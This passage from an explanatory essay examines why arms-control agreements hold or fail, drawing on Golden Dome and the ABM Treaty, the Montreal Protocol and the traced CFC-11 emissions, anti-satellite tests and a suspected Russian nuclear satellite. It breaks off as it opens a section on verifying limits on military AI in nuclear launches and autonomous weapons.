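In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a far more ambitious defence, which he later named Golden Dome. It was to protect the United States from every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. In May 2025 he said that it would cost $175 billion and take three years. A year later the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with about 60 per cent going to interceptors in space.

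The CBO's design has 7,800 of these interceptors but can engage only ten targets at once, because most of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment, as TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports. If the cost rises in proportion, the United States would need about 780 more interceptors, costing some $70 billion over 20 years, for each additional missile a rival launched at the same time. Each missile would cost a tiny fraction of that. Even the full system might not stop a large attack by Russia or China.

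General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years. He says outside estimates misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on it. Defense One (2026) reports that Guetlein has also said the United States will not produce interceptors to destroy missiles soon after launch if they prove unaffordable. Without any interceptors in space, the CBO's estimate falls to $448 billion.

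The first stage has a narrower purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that Guetlein said in September 2026 that by 2028 it should protect against attacks by smaller hostile states and surprise strikes on American leaders, with more advanced technology to follow by 2035. Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert, gives another reason for wanting defences. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that countries can now threaten the United States from far away with non-nuclear missiles, and might use them without expecting nuclear retaliation. If he is right, defences have a value that the calculations of 1972 did not include.

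Funding may limit the Golden Dome programme before technology does. In November 2026, Senate appropriators sharply cut Trump's latest $17 billion request in a draft bill (Lawrence, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, 2026). The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said that work was continuing with money already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

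Russia and China called the plan "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement in May 2025. China has urged the United States to drop it, while the Kremlin has also said that the decision is America's to make and that Russia and the United States should resume talks on nuclear weapons. A defence against a few North Korean missiles would do little against the Russian or Chinese arsenal. But both countries have to consider what the system might become, as the Americans did when they saw one radar in Siberia and feared a nationwide defence. Since New START expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited how many warheads Russia can add in response.

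### A treaty to win time?

The historian John Maurer offers a less cooperative explanation of the ABM Treaty. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018), he argues that governments seek arms control agreements to disarm, to make the military balance more stable, or to gain an advantage over a rival. The cost argument is mainly about stability, but Maurer shows that some of the treaty's most important American supporters wanted an advantage.

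Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American computers and electronics would eventually produce a much better missile defence than the Soviet Union could build. They wanted 12 sites. But in August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over paying for even the first phase, and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard then began to favour strict limits, which would hold the Soviets to the few sites that Congress would allow the United States.

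The Pentagon asked for more missile defences when Congress seemed willing to pay for them. In 1971 it wanted the treaty to allow four American sites for every Soviet one. Later it proposed placing thousands of small interceptors beside American missile silos while the Soviets kept only their site at Moscow. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger rejected this because they thought the Soviets would accept only equality.

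Laird and Packard did get some of what they wanted. They insisted that the United States keep the right to test, although a complete ban would have been easier to check because any test would have been a breach. The treaty also allowed research into new kinds of defence, and Pentagon officials helped to secure the clause that let either side leave. Maurer therefore sees the withdrawal in 2001 as the outcome these officials had hoped for. The treaty had held back Soviet defences while American technology improved.

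The United States may have stayed in the treaty because both sides gained from restraint, or because it was waiting for technology that was not yet ready. Much of the evidence fits both explanations. For example, the Reagan administration stayed in even though it had a clear Soviet violation to justify leaving and some of its officials wanted to test new defences that the treaty seemed to forbid.

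The Pentagon's requests for unequal limits are the best evidence for Maurer's reading, since a government that wanted only a stable balance had no reason to ask for four times as many sites. But they show what one department wanted, and Nixon overruled it. The small defence that the United States built after 2002 counts against the idea that it left the treaty mainly to gain an advantage over Russia. Its forty-four interceptors could not have protected the country from a Russian attack, but they might have stopped a few North Korean missiles. A Golden Dome that stayed within its first-stage aims would fit that pattern, whereas a serious attempt to build the full shield would make Maurer's explanation more convincing.

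## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals

Breaking the ABM Treaty would have gained little because warheads already cost less than interceptors, but the diplomats who wrote the Montreal Protocol in 1987 themselves had to reduce the gain from cheating. They wanted countries to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

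Cutting CFC emissions was not a prisoner's dilemma, at least for the United States. It can look like one with nearly 200 players, because a tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with the rest of the world.

### What the Americans stood to gain

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, gives the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates from the time, in billions of 1985 dollars.

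| | All parties cut CFCs | United States cuts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Cost to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | 1,352 |

R was therefore 3,554 and S was 1,352, while P, with no controls anywhere, was 0. Since S was far above P, the United States would gain by complying even if everyone else cheated. The table has no figure for T, but T could exceed R only if American cuts added less than $21 billion to the benefit the United States got from everyone else's cuts.

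Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The agency projected that without controls, more than five million Americans would die of it by 2165. Nobody can forecast that far ahead with any accuracy, and Sunstein concedes that the agency may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if it overstated the benefits 65-fold, the United States would still have covered its costs by acting alone.

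White House economists also found that the benefits would far exceed the costs. In *Ozone Background Paper*, a memo from the Council of Economic Advisers, Moore (1987) put the benefit of a freeze and a 20 per cent cut at $1,328 billion, and the cost at $13 billion at most. Moore counted only deaths from skin cancer, and assumed that people would not change their behaviour to protect themselves. A further 30 per cent cut would add $106 billion. Moore thought this step also appeared worth its cost, though by a much smaller margin, and noted that it would come only after another scientific, technical and economic review.

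The United States still needed other countries to act. The agency expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50 per cent by 2100 without controls, and by 49 per cent if only the United States cut its emissions, because other countries' emissions would keep growing. With the treaty, it expected a loss of 1.2 per cent.

Other governments were less eager. Britain exported CFCs and listened closely to its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The European Community wanted only a freeze, while the Americans proposed a 95 per cent cut. The two sides agreed to halve CFCs by 1998. Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators. Sunstein suggests that some of these countries also had less to gain, because skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin.

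### DuPont changes sides

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, at first fought regulation. One of its executives told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was "purely speculative". But American consumers more than halved their demand for aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs from most sprays. American producers then had less to lose from an international agreement than their European rivals, and more reason to look for substitutes.

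In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of an international freeze. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and the company was making progress with substitutes. Sunstein thinks public relations probably mattered too, since CFCs were not very profitable. He also thinks American companies expected to beat foreign ones in the market for replacements. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had already developed replacements in secret. GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, shows that any such work was unfinished, because the leading substitutes were still undergoing safety tests in late 1988.

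The United States also applied the treaty in a way that helped producers. According to staff of the Federal Trade Commission, it gave the five American manufacturers tradable production permits in proportion to their 1986 output. Fewer CFCs meant higher prices, so a producer could sell less and still do well. Congress later taxed CFCs, partly to recover some of that windfall.

DuPont's remaining worry was that production would move to countries outside the agreement. A company that complied would then lose sales without doing much to protect the ozone layer.

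### Staying out and breaking the terms

Barrett's theory, used earlier to explain why a threat that works among six countries can fail among twenty, also applies to DuPont's worry. A treaty has to deter countries from staying out as well as from breaking its terms. International law requires countries to keep the treaties they join, but they are free not to join.

One of Barrett's examples has five countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 4 and brings a benefit of 3 to every country, including itself. A country that cuts alone loses 1, but two that agree to cut get 2 each. A third country would get 5 by joining them and 6 by staying out, so it stays out even if signatories always obey the treaty. If all five joined, each would get 11.

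If four countries have joined, they cannot bring in the last one by threatening to abandon the treaty. Each gets 8 by continuing and nothing by stopping, so nobody would believe the threat. They need a penalty that harms them less to impose. Barrett argues that if such a penalty is large enough to keep countries in the treaty, members can easily use it to enforce the terms too, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left.

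Barrett concludes that the threat of stopping their own cuts can keep nearly 200 countries cooperating fully only if cooperation adds little to what they would achieve separately. He says ozone meets this condition because every industrial country had reason to ban CFCs by itself. By American estimates, the treaty was worth $2.2 trillion more to the United States than acting alone. This doesn't necessarily contradict Barrett, because the estimates compare the treaty with a world in which no other country acts. If Europe and Japan would have cut their emissions without the treaty, it added less, and its main benefits were bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving.

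### How the treaty changes the payoffs

The trade restrictions lower T for a country that stays out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and aerosols. The restrictions also raise S, because companies that comply lose fewer customers to those that don't.

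These penalties grow as more countries join. In Barrett's example, suppose members and outsiders stop trading in the restricted goods, and each country loses 0.6 for every country it can no longer trade with. If two of the other four have joined, a country loses 1.2 by staying out. It would lose 2.2 by joining (1 on its own cuts and 1.2 in trade with the two outsiders), so it stays out. If three have joined, it loses 1.8 by staying out and 1.6 by joining, so it joins. The trade ban turns the choice into a stag hunt. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after countries with at least two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so that no early member would be almost alone.

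Payments raise R for developing countries. India and China had pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had caused more than nine-tenths of the problem. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years, and in 1990 the parties set up a fund, which Sunstein puts at $400 million initially, to pay the added cost of switching away from the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund usually releases money in stages as a country meets its targets, which limits how much a government could take before breaking its promise. China's agreement to close its CFC plants, for example, was worth $150 million over about ten years.

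Panels of scientists, engineers and economists review the evidence at least every four years. They help to raise both R and S by finding cheaper ways to comply, though they cannot punish anyone. Many of the engineers come from companies that used CFCs and can test whether a substitute works. The panels also assess requests for exemptions, so that a country with a real need for a banned substance, such as for propellant in asthma inhalers, does not have to choose between cheating and leaving the treaty.

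Their findings let governments tighten the treaty as the science and the technology improved. A summary that the United Nations Environment Programme circulated among governments (UNEP 1989) attributed the Antarctic hole mainly to man-made chlorine and bromine compounds and reported ozone losses of 3 to 5 per cent over part of the northern hemisphere since 1969. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Stricter limits on chemicals already in the treaty bind every member without a new round of ratification, so a country can avoid them only by leaving the treaty.

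The parties first faced a large offender in 1995, when Russia announced it would miss its deadline. They restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close the factories that made them. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

### The missing decline of CFC-11

Countries report their own production, and no international inspectors search for secret factories. But CFCs escape into the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop making CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

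Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that someone was making CFC-11 again. From 2002 to 2012, emissions were steady at about 54,000 tonnes a year and came mostly from old foam. In 2014–2016 they averaged 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Changes in the winds of the upper atmosphere could have accounted for up to half of that increase.

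Most CFC-11 emissions come from the northern hemisphere, and the difference in concentration between the hemispheres had grown by half. Computer models could not reproduce this by changing the winds alone. After 2012, CFC-11 in autumn air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii also began to rise and fall with other industrial gases from eastern Asia. Demolished buildings were an unlikely source, because old foam would have had to leak twice as fast as 15 years earlier. Montzka and colleagues concluded that unreported new production was the most likely explanation.

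About five years passed between the first extra emissions and a published finding. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the air, and natural processes remove only 2 per cent of it a year (Associated Press, 2018). The extra emissions slowed the fall in its concentration but did not stop it. A year's extra emissions added roughly half a part per trillion to a concentration of about 230, and researchers needed several years of data to distinguish this from the effect of a change in the weather.

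Finding the source took another year. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* reports that monitoring stations outside Asia detected no regional increase. But at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, CFC-11 spiked whenever polluted air passed over, and the spikes grew after 2012. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, by members of the research team, explains that they used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, then worked out which pattern of emissions on the ground best matched the spikes. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher (plus or minus 3,000) in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase, and it came mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces.

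The Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* adds that the campaign group's 2018 inquiries found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers. Manufacturers told the group and The New York Times that CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. China had also begun to restrict HCFC-141b, a common substitute that also does some harm to ozone, which may have made CFC-11 more attractive.

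No public evidence shows that the Chinese government planned this. Foam makers and their suppliers profited, while the government had promised to stop production and been paid to do so. The government therefore had little to lose by acting against them. Inspectors closed some illegal plants in 2018 and 2019, although they found far less CFC-11 than the air measurements implied. Measurements published in 2021 showed that emissions still fell quickly.

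| Emissions of CFC-11, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7 |
| Peak years (world 2014–2018, China 2014–2017) | 69 | about 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Each world figure could be off by about 10,000 tonnes, largely because nobody knows exactly how long CFC-11 lasts in the air. That error affects every year in much the same way, so the fall between 2018 and 2019 is more certain, at 18,000 tonnes plus or minus 6,000.

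The cheats probably made much more CFC-11 than they released, because most of it stays in the foam for decades. Unreported production may have averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. The gas already in buildings will leak whatever inspectors do, but it should add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine in the atmosphere. The response came soon enough to prevent the long delay in the ozone layer's recovery that decades of further production would have caused. A treaty can tolerate slow detection when the harm also builds up slowly.

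### Where nobody was measuring

The two Asian stations were sensitive to emissions from only part of China, home to about 35 per cent of its people. Researchers could not locate the rest of the global increase. The networks had no stations suitable for tracing emissions from most of India, Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America. Secret production in one of those regions would still have affected the global average, but nobody could have traced it to a country. An article republished from The Conversation (2019) argued that more stations would help identify future breaches faster.

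The protocol's scientific panel repeated this concern in its 2022 assessment. If countries kept to the treaty, the panel expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. It did not expect the CFC-11 emissions seen so far to change these dates much, but it could not say how much of the gas was still in foam and old equipment.

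The rules also have gaps. Companies may still make CFCs as ingredients for other chemicals, on the assumption that hardly any will escape. But emissions of five less common CFCs rose between 2010 and 2020. Three of them can leak during the legal manufacture of newer refrigerants, but researchers do not know where the other two come from.

### Why climate agreements are harder

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, was similar in form to the Montreal Protocol. But Sunstein cites an estimate by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that it would most likely cost the United States $325 billion, about fifteen times the expected cost of the Montreal Protocol. The figure ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Prominent studies estimated that the benefits to the United States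 would be far lower than the costs, even if every party complied. Sunstein argues that American politicians believed the treaty was a bad deal. He does not endorse the estimates themselves, which other economists thought understated the damage from climate change.

Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer replying to Sunstein, objected that this comparison understates the difference in scale. A handful of companies made most CFCs, whereas greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, farms, steelworks and many other sources.

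A country's incentive to free-ride depends on how the cost of a cut compares with its own share of the benefit. Suppose that preventing a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and saves the world $200 in damage, a tenth of it in one large country. That country gains $30 by not making the cut, though the world loses $150. If new technology lowers the cost to $15, the country gains by making the cut whatever others do. Cheap solar panels and batteries have already made some emissions cuts worthwhile in this way, much as substitutes did for cuts in CFCs.

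The Kyoto Protocol also did little to deter countries from staying out. It had no trade restrictions, and developing countries accepted no limits. The United States never ratified it. Canada ratified it, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew before facing any consequences. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) contrasts this record with the Montreal Protocol's credible sanctions. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. The United States has left it twice, most recently in January 2026.

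Trade restrictions would be harder to apply to carbon. Customs officers can recognise a refrigerator that contains CFCs, but nearly every product takes some energy to make. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a small version of this problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, and decided that banning them was impractical. Since January 2026 the European Union has required importers to pay for the carbon emitted in making their goods, starting with a few materials, including steel, cement and aluminium.

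Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, have been easier to limit than other greenhouse gases. They do not destroy ozone, but they trap a great deal of heat. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to cut them by more than 80 per cent over about three decades, using the same fund as for CFCs and similar trade restrictions. American manufacturers had substitutes to sell and supported the deal. The US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in 2022. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or exempt developing countries.

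## Anti-satellite tests and nuclear weapons in orbit

When a missile destroys a satellite, radars can detect the wreckage within hours, whereas researchers took years to trace the illegal CFCs. A country that has already destroyed a satellite this way also has little reason to do it again, so a ban on such tests should be easy to agree on. Nuclear weapons in orbit looked just as easy to give up in the 1960s, because ground-based missiles did the same job better. Neither kind of restraint is secure, because Russia, China and India have not promised to stop the tests, and Western intelligence services reportedly believe that Russia has built a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon.

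### Four tests and their debris

Since 2007, four countries have each destroyed one of their own satellites with a missile fired from the Earth's surface. Specialists call these missiles direct-ascent weapons because they climb straight to the target without first entering orbit.

| Test | Approximate altitude | Pieces tracked | What became of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, January 2007 | 860 km | More than 3,500 | More than 2,500 still in orbit 18 years later |
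| United States, February 2008 | 250 km | About 175 | All fell within two years |
| India, March 2019 | 280 km | About 130 | All fell within a few years |
| Russia, November 2021 | 480 km | More than 1,500 | Most have fallen |

The Chinese figures come from Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Altitude explains much of the difference between the tests. At 250 kilometres, enough air remains to slow the fragments and bring them down, but at 860 kilometres they can stay up for decades. According to the foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, 2,773 catalogued pieces from all American, Russian, Chinese and Indian tests remain in orbit. The Chinese test must account for about nine-tenths of them.

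The debris makes a test almost impossible to hide. Each fragment follows its own orbit, but all the orbits pass close to the point where the missile struck. Anyone with a good tracking radar can follow the fragments and trace their paths back to the time and place of the collision. Public catalogues show whose satellite has disappeared. China did not confirm its test for twelve days, and by then the Americans had found the debris and told the press.

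The fragments also threaten the country that made them. Two of the seven people on board the International Space Station during the Russian test were Russian. Payload's *Australia Bans Direct-Ascent ASAT Testing* reports that the test forced the crew to take shelter.

### Why a second test adds little

A country's first test shows both its own engineers and other governments that its missile works. Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced India's 2019 test on national television. Good monitoring will not deter a government that wants others to see its new weapon.

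A country gains much less from a second test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that the benefits are small compared with the danger from debris. Engineers can learn most of what they need by aiming a missile at an empty point in space or at another missile that will fall back to Earth. The United States destroyed its satellite in 2008 with a modified missile-defence interceptor, a weapon it regularly tests without leaving debris in orbit.

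A country can still gain something from testing. One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a missile that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single test. A country with a new design may also want to prove that it works, and the Secure World Foundation notes reports that China has a new interceptor.

### The American pledge

In April 2022 the United States became the first country to voluntarily promise not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. No international law forbids such tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2022). The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, 2022).

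The Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022) reports that Canada joined in May, New Zealand in July, Germany and Japan in September, and Britain and South Korea in October. By 2025, 37 countries besides the United States had joined, including the members of the European Union. None of the 37 had ever carried out such a test, so most were promising not to do something they had no plans to do.

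In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution encouraging countries not to carry out these tests. The vote was 155 in favour and nine against, including China and Russia, with nine abstentions, including India (SpaceNews, 2023). The resolution is not binding, and only about a quarter as many countries have made the pledge as voted for it.

China and Russia objected that the resolution did not restrict the weapons themselves and suited a country that had finished its own tests. India said it preferred a legally binding treaty. China and Russia had long proposed a treaty of their own, which would ban weapons placed in space but not anti-satellite missiles kept on the ground. The United States opposed that treaty, partly because it included no means of verification. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* explains that the United States offered no alternative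 for years, then began to propose rules about behaviour instead of trying to define which objects count as weapons.

Each side's proposal suits its own forces. The American pledge restricts tests that endanger satellites, and the United States has more satellites than any other country. The Chinese and Russian treaty would stop American missile defences in space while letting China and Russia keep their missiles. This resembles the search for advantage that Maurer found behind the ABM Treaty, although both proposals could also make space safer.

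A country that makes the pledge may still build and deploy anti-satellite missiles, test them without hitting a satellite, and keep them ready for war. It may also develop satellites that attack other satellites, as well as lasers, radio jammers and cyber weapons. The Secure World Foundation found 13 countries developing such capabilities in 2026, but found that only non-destructive ones were being used in current wars. For example, Russia disabled terminals of the Viasat satellite network with a cyberattack in the first days of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to PISM's *Russia Working on New Space-Based Anti-Satellite Capabilities*.

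No country is publicly known to have carried out a destructive anti-satellite test since November 2021, but this is weak evidence that the pledge works. Countries carried out four such tests between 2007 and 2021, an average of about one every four years. If tests happened at random at that rate, about a quarter of five-year periods would have none.

### Why nobody wanted bombs in orbit

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, according to *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025). Five years later the Outer Space Treaty banned countries from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth.

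The superpowers gave up little, because they then saw orbital weapons mainly as a way to bomb targets on the ground. The Pentagon's research office (DDR&E, 1961) had concluded that ordinary missiles with decoys already worked so well that "bombs in orbit" were not a very serious extra threat. American intelligence agencies wrote in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–9–63* (1963) that the Soviet Union could orbit one or a few nuclear weapons fairly cheaply, but they saw no evidence that it planned to.

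A force large enough to be useful would have cost far more than a few bombs. At any moment, most of the bombs would have been over the wrong part of the Earth, as most of Golden Dome's interceptors would be, whereas a missile on the ground is always within range of its target. The United States had about 40 bases for its nuclear bombers. If each orbiting bomb could reach its target a tenth of the time, the Soviets would have needed about 400 bombs to be able to strike all the bases at once whenever they chose.

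Orbiting bombs would also have been harder to control. Technicians could not have repaired them, and a faulty engine might have dropped one on the wrong country. In *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* (McNamara, 1967), the defence secretary said that leaving a bomb in orbit brought "no advantage". A bomb left there would give the Americans extra warning and a chance to destroy it.

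McNamara announced that the Soviets seemed to be testing a missile that would enter a low orbit and come down before completing a full orbit. It could pass under some American warning radars and arrive up to ten minutes sooner than an ordinary missile. But it carried a much smaller payload for the size of its rocket and was too inaccurate to destroy missiles in their silos. The United States had considered such a weapon and rejected it. The Soviets later deployed 18 of these missiles on the ground, ready to launch, and retired them in the early 1980s.

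McNamara said that the Soviet missile did not break the treaty because it would not complete an orbit. Edward Welsh, who ran the president's space council, disagreed because the treaty does not mention full orbits, and an object is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way round. He accepted that the tests were legal if the missiles carried no warheads. The ban required both countries to give up little, but it still left them room to argue about what counted as a breach.

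### Why nobody looks inside satellites

President Eisenhower had proposed a ban in 1960, with inspection of spacecraft. Under President Kennedy, a secret committee of officials reconsidered the idea. According to Porteous, defence officials feared that foreign inspectors would learn about American spy satellites, which were so secret that the government did not acknowledge the agency running them until 1992. They also doubted that inspectors could find a small warhead, and the United States had no way to detect one already in orbit. The committee unanimously advised Kennedy to oppose any ban.

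Kennedy overruled it. In July 1962 he questioned whether the United States had to insist on inspection for every subject, and asked how well it could check a ban on its own. The Soviets also opposed inspection, and The Space Review reports that they agreed to a ban in 1963 only on condition that nobody would inspect payloads before launch. Both countries endorsed a UN General Assembly resolution that October, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty made the ban binding. The treaty lets countries visit one another's bases on the Moon but gives them no right to inspect satellites.

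This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. The superpowers avoided it because a small breach hardly mattered. One of Kennedy's advisers said that "100 to 500 objects" in orbit would be a reason to worry. The Americans could not have seen what was inside so many satellites, but they could have counted the launches. They could also detect a nuclear explosion in space with the Vela satellites they launched to monitor the 1963 test ban.

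In a memo filed with the transcript of McNamara's press conference, the White House aide Spurgeon Keeny wrote that the government had not thought through what to do if a Soviet weapon system circled the Earth several times with no evidence of a warhead on board. He noted that the treaty banned carrying nuclear weapons into orbit but not developing or testing a vehicle that could carry them.

### The Russian satellite

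That problem became urgent in February 2024, when the American government disclosed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, which unnamed officials said was nuclear. They were especially interested in Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia had launched two years earlier into an orbit with unusually high radiation, supposedly to test electronics. The German research institute SWP (2025) reports a consensus that Cosmos 2553 is not a live weapon. American media, citing government sources, have said it carries a dummy warhead. If so, Russia has not broken the ban, but its explanation for the satellite is false.

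On 24 April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Vetoes U.N. Security Council Resolution on Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2024) reports that President Putin had denied any intention to put nuclear weapons in space, and that American officials asked why Russia would then veto the text. Russia said the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space. The veto is suspicious but proves little, since Russia remained bound by the treaty, and a government planning to cheat could have voted for the resolution without losing anything.

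The warnings have since become more specific. In November 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency again reported that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon that could disable thousands of satellites (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Days later, German media reported that a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S had sat fully built near Moscow for several years and that Russia could launch it before the end of the year. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) describes Sputnik-S as a suspected operational version of Cosmos 2553.

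The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda, and the German government would not confirm them. Jeffrey Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, warns that the German stories say both that Russia "could" launch the satellite and that it "apparently plans" to, so readers cannot tell how confident the intelligence services are. By 5 December nobody had reported a launch.

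If Russia does launch Sputnik-S, other countries will be able to see the launch and track the satellite, but not tell by watching whether it carries a bomb. Intelligence services may have good evidence from spies or intercepted messages, but publishing it could expose their sources. If they keep it secret, Russia can deny that the satellite is armed.

### When one bomb is enough

A single orbiting bomb may be enough to threaten satellites, although McNamara said of such a bomb in 1967 that "One is of no value to them." Porteous cites a Pentagon study which found that one small nuclear explosion at high altitude could disable every unhardened satellite in low orbit within weeks to months. About 90 per cent of satellites are now in low orbit, and most belong to companies that have saved money by omitting heavy radiation protection. Defense One (2024) reports that the extra radiation from an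 explosion might last a year.

During the Cold War, the Soviets developed non-nuclear weapons to attack American early-warning satellites, which were fairly few. Today the United States and its allies rely on thousands of satellites. Ukraine's army uses Starlink, SpaceX's network of communications satellites, and Russian diplomats said in 2022 that satellites with both civilian and military uses could be legitimate targets. The Jamestown Foundation's *Rumors Spread of Russia's Prospective Use of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* notes that the Russian military knows it cannot disable such a network by hitting one satellite. As these networks have grown, ordinary anti-satellite missiles have therefore become less useful and nuclear ones more useful.

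Golden Dome could further raise the gain from cheating. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) argues that the planned space interceptors give Russia more reason to want a weapon that could destroy them and their tracking satellites all at once. Two NATO countries' intelligence services suspect that Russia is also developing a non-nuclear weapon that would release clouds of shrapnel among Starlink satellites, according to Leicester's *How Russia could combat Musk's domination of space* (2025). The Outer Space Treaty's ban would not cover this weapon because it applies only to weapons of mass destruction.

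However, Russia would gain less from breaking the treaty than the value of destroying the satellites, because it could already explode an ordinary missile's warhead in space, as the United States did in 1962. Keeping the weapon in orbit would mainly remove the warning that a missile launch gives, and perhaps let Russia threaten satellites without seeming to start a nuclear attack on the ground. William Alberque, a former NATO official, told Cook (2026) in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* that an explosion would also harm Russian and Chinese satellites. That harm is a strong reason not to use the weapon, but a weaker reason not to deploy it as a threat.

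The threat of retaliation in kind has weakened too. American policy in 1963 was to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space only "so long as the USSR refrains". If the United States now put its own nuclear anti-satellite weapon into orbit, it would be threatening an environment it depends on far more than Russia does. It could instead protect its satellites better, keep spares ready to launch, or persuade China to press Moscow.

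Technical obstacles to inspection in orbit seem to remain, although Porteous argues that better sensors and satellites that can approach others have left only political ones. A warhead's radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so an inspecting satellite would have to come very close, and shielding could still hide much of the radiation. Inspectors could get far better readings by placing a detector beside the payload before launch. But Russia would have to let them in, and would probably demand to see American spy satellites in return.

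## Military AI: nuclear launch decisions and autonomous weapons

Two proposed limits on military AI are very hard to check. One would reserve every decision to use nuclear weapons for humans. The other would ban or restrict autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without further human input once someone has switched them on. Inspectors have nothing to measure that would show whether a person or a computer will decide to fire a weapon, whereas they can at least look for radiation when checking a satellite for a nuclear bomb.

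Governments seem to see little gain in letting a computer launch their nuclear weapons, and American and Chinese leaders have endorsed human control of nuclear launches. Governments do seem to see a large gain in letting drones choose their own targets, and more than a decade of United Nations talks has produced no treaty on autonomous weapons.

### Lasers and submarines

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to limit weapons from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They explain success and failure by desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable to governments if the weapon seems horrible compared with its military value. It is feasible if only a few countries need to take part and they can agree on a clear line, obey it and check whether others do. Horror alone has little effect, since nuclear weapons are far worse than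 poison gas but the countries that have them value them too much to give them up.

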